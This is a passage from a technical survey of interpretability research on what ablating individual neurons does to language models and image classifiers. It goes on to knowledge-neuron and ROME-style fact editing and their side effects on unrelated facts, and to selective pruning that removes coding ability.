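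Training also affects how much a single unit matters. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with dropout, silencing a random half of the units in the last convolutional layer at each training step. Losing one unit of that layer then harmed the worst-hit class much less, because training had spread the information over many units. Units in the preceding layer became more important.

Morcos and colleagues found that networks that had to memorise randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as units were removed. They suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to disturb something the network uses. A layer crowded with features should be fragile for the same reason.

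### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A recurrent network reads text in sequence, here one byte (roughly one letter) at a time, and updates an internal state after each step. This network's state had 4,096 units, one of which tracked whether the review was favourable. Using that unit alone, they classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent using all the units. Fixing the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote made it produce positive or negative reviews, though the negative ones sometimes included positive sentences.

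Radford and colleagues inferred that this one number holds almost everything the model retains about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training new classifiers with and without the unit on four sets of reviews. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
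|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8 | 87.5 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9 | 87.0 | 90.7 | 91.8 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 91.5 |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered performance by at most 0.7 points. Donnelly and Roegiest also used the Stanford reviews to train a classifier on each of 1,000 random sets of 100 units. Most did better than the classifier that used only the sentiment neuron. So although the neuron summarizes sentiment well, the rest of the state contains the same information.

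However, this experiment doesn't show how well the language model itself would perform without the neuron. The model ran intact, so the neuron could influence all the other units as the model processed the text, and the new classifier could learn to use any effects the neuron had on those units. The language model can't adapt in this way because its weights are fixed. To find out how much it relies on the neuron, one would have to hold the neuron at a neutral value while the model processes text, and measure the loss on both reviews and text unrelated to sentiment.

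The result is also consistent with Radford and colleagues' success in steering the model. Fixing a neuron at an extreme value can strongly change the output even if other units carry the same information. A feature direction with one large entry and many small ones would explain both findings. In later language models, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that a single direction in activation space captures most of the feature. If the same is true of the recurrent network, the sentiment neuron may simply be the axis closest to that network's sentiment direction.

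### The French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues did measure the effect on other text, for MLP neurons in the Pythia family of transformer language models. They looked for context neurons, which respond to a whole kind of text, by averaging each neuron's activation over whole passages and finding those whose average separated one kind of passage from the rest. They then fixed individual neurons at zero, including one for French, one for the programming language Go and one for US patent documents, and measured the loss on different kinds of text.

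In the model with 70 million parameters, which has about 12,000 neurons, zeroing a single neuron raised the loss on French by 8 per cent on average and left other contexts nearly unaffected. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, the increase on French was only 0.2 per cent. If both models started with a perplexity of 20 on French, these increases would raise it to 25.4 and 20.1 respectively.

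The larger model may have several neurons for different aspects of French, so each matters less. Gurnee and colleagues found signs that larger models split some features this way. Later layers may also compensate for the missing neuron.

The French neuron also responds to French names and to words in other languages that are associated with France. Zeroing it could therefore affect the model's predictions on an English article about Paris. This would be collateral damage if the aim was to remove only the model's ability to handle French, but it follows from the neuron's main function and isn't evidence of a second, unrelated one.

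Gurnee and colleagues chose these neurons because they separated contexts very well, so the neurons are probably among the most specific in the models. Many neurons in the early layers are less specific. For example, the researchers found three neurons in one layer that each respond to "social security" and many other phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations the researchers observed. If the three contribute equally, zeroing one would remove a third of the signal for "social security" and weaken the signal for many unrelated phrases.

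A rare second function is hard to rule out, even for the French neuron. A phrase that occurs once in a million tokens has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a test text of 100,000 tokens. Gurnee and colleagues think such rare features may be the greatest obstacle to proving that a neuron has only one meaning.

### How later layers compensate

Removing an important component may do little damage because later layers compensate for its absence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They measured the logit of the model's top answer, which is its score before conversion to a probability.

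A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to this logit. If later layers didn't react, ablating the layer would lower the logit by about that amount. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the loss. In one example, after they ablated the attention block in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less.

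In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, rather than whole layers, and tested the models on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. They found this self-repair in several families of models, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model even gave the correct token a higher logit without the head.

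Part of the self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer compensated for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined.

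Another part comes from normalisation, which made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Before computing its prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream ends up larger than before.

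Normalisation can cause side effects even when features share no neurons. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and a component contributes a vector of length 3, perpendicular to everything else. Removing it shortens the stream to about 9.5, so normalisation makes every other feature about 5 per cent larger. Removing a contribution of length 0.1, which is more plausible for a single neuron, would enlarge the others by only 0.005 per cent.

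Layers also cancel part of each other's output when nothing has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found this in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026). The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

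Zeroing a neuron may therefore also remove some of the next layer's opposition to it, so the net effect would be smaller than expected from the neuron's output vector. Patrawala and colleagues studied whole layers, so their results don't show how large this effect is for single neurons. The effect also can't explain all self-repair, since they didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, where Rushing and Nanda observed neurons compensating for an ablated head.

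Because of self-repair, an ablation can understate how much the intact model uses a neuron. It doesn't understate the practical damage, because the compensation also happens when people use the altered model. But if later layers compensate better for the loss of French than for the loss of the neuron's other functions, the neuron will look less specific to French than it is.

### The choice of replacement value

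The measured damage also includes any harm from the replacement value itself, which Li and Janson call spoofing. A bad value can make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or it can create a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that did the least damage. Replacing a component's output with any constant deletes the same information, so any extra damage from using zero or the average must come from spoofing. They tested attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 on the task of choosing the right name in sentences about two people. For the median component, the best constant did only 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, so almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation was due to the choice of zero. The best constant did 33 per cent as much damage as mean ablation.

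Zero is probably a better ablation value for MLP neurons, because many of them are at or near zero on most inputs. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their average in ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* compared replacement values for coordinates inside attention heads, which it also calls neurons. With all its neurons intact, the language model Mistral 7B predicted 60 per cent of tokens correctly. The researchers then replaced the values of a random half of these neurons.

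| Replacement value | Tokens predicted correctly by Mistral 7B |
|---|---|
| Each neuron's most common value | 51% |
| Each neuron's average | 50% |
| Zero | 48% |
| Activations from randomly generated text | 18–27% |

The ranking was different in other models. When the researchers replaced 90 per cent of the neurons in RoBERTa, an older language model, using zero worked slightly better than using the average and clearly better than using the most common value.

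The wrong replacement value can make a neuron that represents one feature look like it represents several. If a French neuron has an activation of 0.3 on all other text, setting it to zero also changes what later layers receive on English and Python, while setting it to 0.3 changes only what they receive on French. Damage that disappears with a better replacement value is therefore not evidence that the neuron represents several features.

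### Super weights

Some parameters are so important that removing just one can ruin a model's performance on all kinds of text. Yu and colleagues called them super weights in 2024. The ones they reported are in the down-projection, so each is part of one neuron's output vector, and ablating that neuron would also disable the super weight.

Not all models seem to have super weights that are so easy to find. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that super weights are critical in two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In some other models, zeroing the largest weights had no effect, so a large weight isn't necessarily a super weight. The paper attributes the phenomenon to patterns of unusually large activations that differ between model families.

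Ablating the neuron behind a super weight would damage French, Python and arithmetic. This could mean that the neuron carries features for all three, or that it has one function the whole model depends on. Testing many kinds of input helps distinguish these cases. Zeroing a neuron shared by a limited number of features should mainly hurt inputs that contain those features, whereas removing a super weight hurts almost everything.

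### Ablation as a test for superposition

If zeroing a neuron damages several unrelated abilities, and the researcher has ruled out a bad replacement value and a super weight, the neuron is probably polysemantic. This doesn't establish superposition, because perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons, as in the rotated layer described earlier, would cause the same damage. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes other possible causes, including features that the network doesn't represent as directions.

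A lack of visible damage does not rule out superposition either. If every feature is spread over 1,000 neurons, experiments like those on French or youth hostels could easily fail to detect the damage from zeroing one of them.

Single-unit ablations are better suited to testing whether features line up with neurons. Zhou and colleagues compared removing a unit with removing a random direction. To remove a random direction, they applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero and reversed the rotation. If features did not tend to line up with units, both kinds of removal should do similar damage. In both networks they tested, removing a unit harmed the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did, but the difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

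The features in those networks were therefore more closely aligned with individual units than chance would produce. This is evidence against every feature being spread evenly over the whole layer, but it is compatible with neurons having one main feature and several weaker ones, as many neurons did in the toy networks that computed absolute values.

To detect the weaker features, researchers could choose test inputs based on the neuron's activations. For example, they could zero the neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" and measure how well the model predicts the words that follow each phrase. If the model uses the neuron for both, its predictions should get worse after both phrases, but not after phrases that leave the neuron inactive.

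## Editing facts through neurons and the effect on unrelated facts

Switching neurons off can make a model less likely to output "Dublin" as the capital of Ireland, but it can't make the model output a city the researcher chooses. To do that, researchers change what the neurons add to the residual stream, which also affects every other prompt that activates the same neurons. Facts are well suited to measuring this damage because researchers can test thousands of others whose answers should stay the same.

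### Finding knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons responsible for individual facts in BERT, which has 36,864 MLP neurons in 12 layers. They treated each fact as a subject, a relation and an answer (Ireland, capital, Dublin) and tested it with fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". Their dataset contained 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, with about nine prompt wordings for each relation.

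To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value a in 20 steps and added up the gradients along the way:

score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Here P is the probability of the right answer and P′ is the rate at which it changes with the neuron's activation. If only this neuron changes, as in the formula, the integral equals P(a) − P(0). The score therefore estimates how much the probability of the right answer falls when the neuron is set to zero.

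For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least 20 per cent of the highest score. They then discarded neurons that didn't recur across most wordings of the same fact, since those might respond to the wording rather than the fact. They first required a neuron to appear in 70 per cent of a fact's prompts, then adjusted that threshold until each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact. They ended up with an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers.

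Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations. Editing a fact about one capital city might therefore disturb facts about other capitals but should hardly affect facts about birthplaces. However, the count leaves out weak contributions. A neuron with one main function and several minor ones, like many in the toy networks that computed absolute values, could score below the cut-off for every fact it contributes to only slightly.

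Larger models also seem to use some of the same neurons for facts of the same kind. In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) zeroed the 1 per cent of neurons most important for one kind of fact, such as nationalities or capitals, in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on that kind of fact fell by over 90 per cent, compared with 8 to 9 per cent when they zeroed a random 1 per cent of neurons. These figures don't include accuracy on other kinds of facts, so they can't show that the neurons are specific to one kind.

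### Suppressing and rewriting knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues found that zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. A probability of 0.60, for example, would fall to 0.43 or rise to 0.79. When they instead chose the neurons with the highest activations, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.5 per cent.

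The selection method partly guarantees the first result, because the score already estimates the effect of zeroing a neuron. In a more independent test on web text, the knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject, and −0.018 on random passages. On average, they respond far more to their own fact than to typical text, but they could still have a second function that is too rare to affect these averages noticeably.

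To replace an answer, Dai and colleagues changed each chosen neuron's output vector from v to v − t + 8t′, where t and t′ are the model's vectors for the old and new words. They first excluded neurons shared by at least 10 per cent of the facts with the same relation. The edit changed the model's top answer in 48.5 per cent of cases and made the new answer the top one in 34.4 per cent. The same edit to random neurons changed the top answer in 4.7 per cent of cases and never produced the intended one.

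They concluded that the edits had little effect on other facts. But in their control, editing random neurons raised perplexity by 10.1 on prompts with the same relation and by 4.3 on prompts with other relations, so this way of editing does some harm whichever neurons are edited. An edited neuron pushes the model towards the new word whenever it is active, even if it had almost no influence on the answer before. Damage from such an edit is therefore weak evidence that the neuron had other functions.

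Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations. For each relation, they chose the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts' knowledge neurons and set those neurons' output vectors to zero.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
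| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

Loss always rose much more on the erased relation than on the average of the others, but that average covers many relations. Erasing work location raised the loss by 0.88 on that relation and by an average of 0.10 on the others. If the others are the 33 remaining relations, weighted equally, their increases add up to about 3.2, more than three times the increase on the target. Erasing place of birth appears more specific, with a total of 0.35 for the others and 0.73 for the target, but the model could barely predict these birthplaces before the edit, when its perplexity was 1,450.

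A commenter called Paul raised a related objection in the forum thread *knowledge neurons in pretrained transformers*, which discussed the first version of the paper. In that version, removing about 0.02 per cent of BERT's neurons lowered the probability of correct answers to other questions by 0.4 per cent, which the paper described as almost no change. Paul pointed out that BERT's training switches off a random 10 per cent of neurons at a time, so it should tolerate losing a few. If removing each 0.02 per cent lowered the probability as much as removing the knowledge neurons did, removing 10 per cent would cut it to about 13 per cent of its original value. The knowledge neurons therefore probably matter more to other facts than random neurons do. Paul accepted that they matter most for their own fact, but saw no evidence that they affect only that fact.

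### Tests on other models and on grammar

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) compared editing methods on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 7,500 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The efficacy score is the percentage of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same percentage for reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score applies the two-word comparison described earlier to neighbouring subjects, such as other physicists in the Curie example.

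| GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing knowledge neurons raised efficacy by 6.5 points and lowered the neighbourhood score by 5.2, a loss almost as large as the gain. ROME raised efficacy by 77.8 points and lowered the neighbourhood score by only 2.7, but it did much worse on GPT-J when the edited statement preceded the question.

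The poor result for knowledge neurons might be due to interference from their other functions, but the method might also choose the wrong neurons, or a few neurons might not control the answer. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, argue that it may be too rigid to assume that each fact belongs to a few neurons.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar, where the correct answer is easier to define. In sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", BERT has to predict a word, here "those", that agrees with the noun. The search found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". The plural neuron appeared in the results for every word pair containing "these" or "those" and for none of the singular pairs.

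Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" less probable and most singular words more probable. It also made "scattered" less probable, likely because that word usually comes before a plural noun, although "scattered rioting" is also correct. This side effect is predictable from the neuron's main function, just as removing a bed detector predictably impairs recognition of youth hostels.

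Zeroing these neurons rarely changed which word BERT rated more likely. In the task with the largest effect, accuracy fell from 100 to 94.8 per cent. Niu and colleagues cite success rates of 1.66 to 47.86 per cent for knowledge-neuron edits to facts, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that the neurons hold patterns of word use, and that the rest of the model determines the final output.

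They also found that ROME's edits can be too narrow. After they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After they changed whom to see for a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, the model's answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist. An edit this dependent on wording can score well on tests of neighbouring facts without having replaced the original fact in the model.

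### ROME and overlapping keys

ROME changes a layer's output vectors by multiples of one shared vector. It therefore edits a direction in weight space, and one can calculate how an edit affects another fact.

Let W be the layer's down-projection matrix, which ROME treats as a memory. The layer's activations at the last token of the subject's name form a key k, and the output Wk is the value that later layers read. To edit fact 1, ROME averages the key k₁ over the subject's name after 50 random openings. It then searches for a value v₁ that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Pierre Curie is a". Finally, it replaces W with

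W′ = W + e(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁), where e = v₁ − Wk₁

C records how strongly the neurons are active, separately and together, on a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k₁ gives Wk₁ + e, which is v₁, as intended. For another fact with key k₂, the layer's output changes by

W′k₂ − Wk₂ = p × e, where p = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The number p measures the overlap between the keys. When p is 0, the edit does not change the second fact's value, and when p is 0.3, it shifts that value by 30 per cent of the full edit.

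Dividing by C reduces the overlap that comes from neurons active on most text. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the edited fact has the key (1, 1, 0) while another fact has the key (1, 0, 1), so both use the first neuron. Without C, p would be 0.5. But if the first neuron's average squared activation is ten times that of the other two, and the neurons are otherwise unrelated, p falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, because ROME makes most of its change in the second neuron, which the other fact doesn't use.

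A knowledge-neuron edit within one layer similarly changes the output on any prompt by 8t′ − t times the sum of the chosen neurons' activations. ROME instead uses a weighted sum of all the activations in the layer. Among all edits to the layer that store v₁ exactly, including edits to only a few neurons, ROME's weights give the smallest total squared change on the sample text. The formula therefore agrees with the earlier prediction that changing individual neurons causes more side effects than changing a direction. However, a small average change could still include large changes to particular facts.

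Editing a fact puts other facts about the same subject most at risk. GPT models process text from left to right, so the computation at the last token of "Pierre Curie" can't depend on whether the rest of the prompt is about his profession or his nationality. Both facts have nearly the same key, so p is close to 1. If the keys were identical, any change to W would alter the layer's output equally for both facts, however many neurons the layer had or the edit changed. Only later layers could keep the two answers apart.

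*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether edits to GPT-J change closely related facts, such as a player's nationality after an edit to the player's team. On average, a single ROME edit turned correct answers into wrong ones for 66 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same. Meng and colleagues had found a drop of only about 4 points in GPT-J's neighbourhood score, but that score uses different subjects and compares only two words.

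The damage rose with the similarity between the edited fact's key and the keys of the facts to be preserved, as the formula predicts. It rose even more clearly when the preserved facts' keys were densely clustered. Huang and colleagues describe these patterns as correlations because they grouped existing facts and did not vary the overlap themselves.

### Damage from repeated edits

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended the formula to a series of edits. After n edits, the value of an unrelated fact has changed by

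p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

where pᵢ is its overlap with the fact changed in edit i. The same formula applies to facts edited earlier, except that only later edits can disturb them. After 1,000 edits, the first edited fact has been exposed to 999 later changes and the last one to none.

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap between facts, p, in several families of models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3. They found overlap in every layer of every model. The values averaged zero and most were close to zero, but a few were large. Larger models had less overlap. They concluded that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails.

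The formula establishes that overlapping keys cause interference, but overlap alone isn't evidence of superposition as defined earlier. A key combines many features. The keys for Lyon and Marseille could overlap because both contain features for French cities, even if the features' directions were all perpendicular to each other. A model can also store more facts than it has neurons without having more features than neurons. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, and the dataset used to test ROME has 20,391 subjects, so their keys can't all be perpendicular. But the model could still represent those subjects as combinations of a few thousand features.

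How quickly the damage grows also depends on whether the changes from different edits point the same way. Hu and colleagues write that interference accumulates linearly. Suppose each of 1,000 edits has an overlap of 0.01 with some other fact. If all the changes point the same way, they add up to ten times the size of one edit. If they are independent and as often positive as negative, they add up to only about 0.3 times. An average overlap of zero suggests the slower growth for a typical fact. But the damage could be much greater for facts related to many of the edits, and each new edit may have to be larger because it starts from weights that earlier edits have damaged.

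Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested whether the damage extends beyond facts. They edited GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, then measured their performance on eight tasks, including mathematical problems, summarisation and sentiment classification. Performance declined as they made more edits with ROME. It usually also declined when they put more facts into a single MEMIT edit. MEMIT is a version of ROME that spreads many edits over several layers. With the knowledge-neuron method, a single edit reduced performance on every task to almost zero.

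A shared function could explain such a collapse, but so could the size of the edit. Adding a large word vector to a neuron that is active on most text would disrupt the model's output on most text, whatever the neuron normally does. Damaging a neuron with a super weight could cause a similar collapse. Editing random neurons with similar activations would help distinguish these explanations.

Gu and colleagues attribute the side effects to excessive changes to the weights, which make the model overfit to the edited facts. They keep only the entries of the edit that change the original weights most in relative terms, and set the rest to zero. This preserved more than 94 per cent of the editing performance and greatly reduced the side effects. Their explanation is compatible with interference between keys, because the damage from an edit is p × e, so reducing the size of the edit helps even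 if the overlap stays the same.

### Side effects through attention

An edit can also affect facts whose keys don't overlap with the edited fact's key, as in the earlier example of the Louvre and Obama's birthplace. The edit changes the residual stream at the word "Louvre", and attention can carry that change to the end of the prompt.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that many edits rely on this effect. They trained one mask on 3,000 edits covering ten relations. The mask zeroes the same positions in the edited weight matrix, whichever fact the edit changed. They trained it to make the original answer more probable than the new one while removing few weights and keeping the model's other predictions close to the original.

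They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits that they hadn't used in training.

| Method and model | Weights removed from edited layer | Unseen edits reversed | Perplexity: original → edited → masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 17.8 → 44.5 → 25.7 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 9.5 → 9.6 → 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 7.4 → 8.1 → 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 17.8 → 17.9 → 19.0 |
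| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 9.5 → 10.8 → 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 7.4 → 7.7 → 7.7 |

The mask couldn't have learned the original answers to the unseen facts, so the model must still have contained them. ROME and MEMIT had suppressed the old facts without erasing them. Holmov and colleagues traced the suppression to later attention layers in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2. The edit writes an unusually strong signal, later layers attend too strongly to it, and the original answer loses influence. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the edited answer an average probability of 0.87, while the original model gave its own answers an average of 0.045.

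Applying the mask before editing reduced the success rate from 98 to 38 per cent. Most edits therefore depended on the masked weights, but some worked without them.

Wang and others (2025), cited by Holmov and colleagues, linked excessive attention to edited subjects with damage to unrelated facts. This damage can occur even when no neuron serves both the edited fact and the unrelated one. If many edits rely on the same attention effect, their side effects may reinforce each other even when the facts have little in common.

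The perplexity figures suggest that the common mechanism also causes some of the general damage. In GPT-2 XL, the mask undid most of the increase caused by ROME. In LLaMA-3.2, however, it raised perplexity further, so removing those weights does some damage itself.

### Methods meant to limit the damage

Researchers have tried several ways to make edits more specific. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) introduced FiNE, which chooses the MLP neurons to edit more carefully. AlphaEdit restricts a ROME-style edit to directions that a set of protected keys doesn't use. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) gives each edit a learned switch to apply it only to relevant prompts. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) edits features from a transcoder.

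| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | Output vectors of about four neurons |
| FiNE | Selected neurons |
| ROME | A direction in the weights of one layer |
| MEMIT | Directions in the weights of several layers |
| AlphaEdit | Directions in the weights that protected keys don't use |
| ALOE | Adds switched edit vectors to one layer's output |
| SCAN | Adds changes along transcoder features and leaves the weights alone |

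FiNE addresses unwanted changes to other facts about the same subject. According to *Precise Localization of Memories*, earlier methods often respond to a change of subject but not to a change of relation, so an edit to someone's birthplace may also change the answer about their employer. FiNE improved locality without lowering the overall success rate. This doesn't contradict the calculation that ROME causes the smallest average change, because that calculation covers one layer and general text. Neurons that become active only after the model has read the relation can separate two facts that have the same key in ROME, so editing neurons is not always less specific than editing a direction.

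AlphaEdit allows only weight changes Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ is a matrix of keys to protect. The edit then has exactly zero overlap with every protected key. If the protected keys spanned every direction in the layer, the only permitted change would be Δ = 0, so the method needs them to leave some directions free. It guarantees nothing for keys outside the protected set.

AlphaEdit can't separate facts with the same key either, and in tests by Huang and colleagues it changed 71 per cent of the neighbouring facts it should have left alone, slightly more than ROME. Its results after many edits depend heavily on the model. Li and colleagues made between 839 and 1,301 edits on each of three datasets and measured locality, which is how often answers to unrelated prompts stayed the same as the unedited model's. AlphaEdit's locality was between 0.84 and 1.00 for Llama 2, but only 0.33 to 0.58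 for Llama 3.1.

ALOE controls which prompts an edit affects. For each edit, it learns an address in activation space from reworded versions of the edit's prompt and from questions about a different relation of the same subject. If a prompt's activations don't match the address closely enough, the edit contributes nothing. In ROME, even a small overlap applies part of the edit.

Locality was between 0.98 and 1.00 for all three models, and at least 95 per cent of the edits succeeded on their original prompts. When Li and colleagues removed the step that calibrates the switches, locality fell by 96.5 points. This drop is strong evidence that the damage in this system came from edits acting on the wrong prompts. The drawback was that edits worked on only 22 to 47 per cent of reworded prompts, because most rewordings did not activate the switch.

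SCAN also uses a switch, although Liu and colleagues attribute its specificity to its use of transcoder features. It finds the features that contributed to the old answer, changes their output vectors to produce the new answer, and adds the difference to the model's activations. On later prompts, it applies the edit only if the active features sufficiently match those stored with the edit. Models edited with SCAN kept their general abilities after 3,000 edits, while models edited with other methods deteriorated and eventually collapsed.

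That result can't show whether transcoder features are less tangled than neurons. A mathematical problem is unlikely to match the features stored for an edit about Pierre Curie, so SCAN would usually leave the model's answer unchanged even if the edited features had many functions. Adding the same matching check to a neuron edit would give a fairer comparison. Other studies have split knowledge neurons into features, as described in "Removing one concept: neurons compared with feature directions".

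## Pruning groups of neurons to remove one capability

Developers sometimes want to remove a whole capability, such as writing code, while leaving the rest of the model intact. One way is to delete the neurons the capability uses most. This can mean deleting thousands of neurons, so even if each one contributes only slightly to other capabilities, losing them all could cause serious collateral damage.

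### Choosing the neurons

Targeted pruning needs two datasets. The forget set contains examples of the unwanted capability, and the retain set contains what the model should still be able to do. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, call their version selective pruning and give each neuron the score

score = I(forget) / (I(retain) + ε)

where I is the neuron's importance on a dataset and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They usually define importance as the average size of the neuron's activation, ignoring its sign. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text therefore scores about 6.

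They delete the 2 per cent of MLP neurons with the highest scores, measure accuracy on both datasets, recalculate the scores and repeat until no neurons are left. Recalculating matters because other neurons may take over the function of the deleted ones, an effect called self-repair.

As more neurons are pruned, the accuracy lost on the forget set can be plotted against the accuracy lost on the retain set. The two losses would grow roughly together if no neurons were specialised, whereas accuracy on the forget set would collapse before the retain set lost anything if the capability had neurons entirely of its own.

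### Removing coding ability

Pochinkov and Schoots applied this to OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa, four families of language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The forget set was GitHub code, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, with its GitHub portion removed. In every model, accuracy fell more on code than on general text.

In the largest OPT model, pruning that reduced accuracy on code by about 35 per cent also reduced accuracy on general text by 5 per cent. When the reduction on code reached 80 per cent, the reduction on general text reached 20 per cent. General accuracy therefore fell more than twice as much per point of code accuracy removed in the later part of the pruning as in the first part. This would be expected if neurons range from fairly specialised to widely shared and the method deletes the most specialised ones first.

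The perplexity results are similar. When perplexity on code had risen 64-fold, perplexity on general text had doubled. Because loss is the logarithm of perplexity, it rose six times as much on code as on general text, but doubling the perplexity on general text is still serious damage.

Similar capabilities were harder to separate. Removing Python while keeping code in general worked less well than removing code while keeping general text. In image classifiers, by contrast, recognizing birds was easy to separate from recognizing everything else.

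Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned attention neurons, which are coordinates inside the attention heads. The table shows the largest difference, in percentage points, between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text.

| Neurons pruned | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

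MLP neurons were more specialised than attention neurons in every model except Pythia, which is also the only one of the four trained without dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make capabilities harder to separate, because it encourages redundancy. They now suggest that it makes neurons more specialised, citing earlier work in which dropout suppressed superposition. Zhou and colleagues found that dropout made an image classifier less dependent on any single unit, which is compatible with this suggestion because several units could specialise in the same thing. But the four models also differ in their training data and design, so isolating the effect of dropout would require comparing models that are otherwise identical.

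Removing a narrower capability seemed to do less collateral damage. When Pochinkov and Schoots removed the class "rocket" from an image classifier with 100 classes, accuracy on rockets fell from 93.9 per cent to zero, while average accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8 to 89.4 per cent. But if each class has the same number of test images, the losses across the other 99 classes add up to about 40 percentage points.

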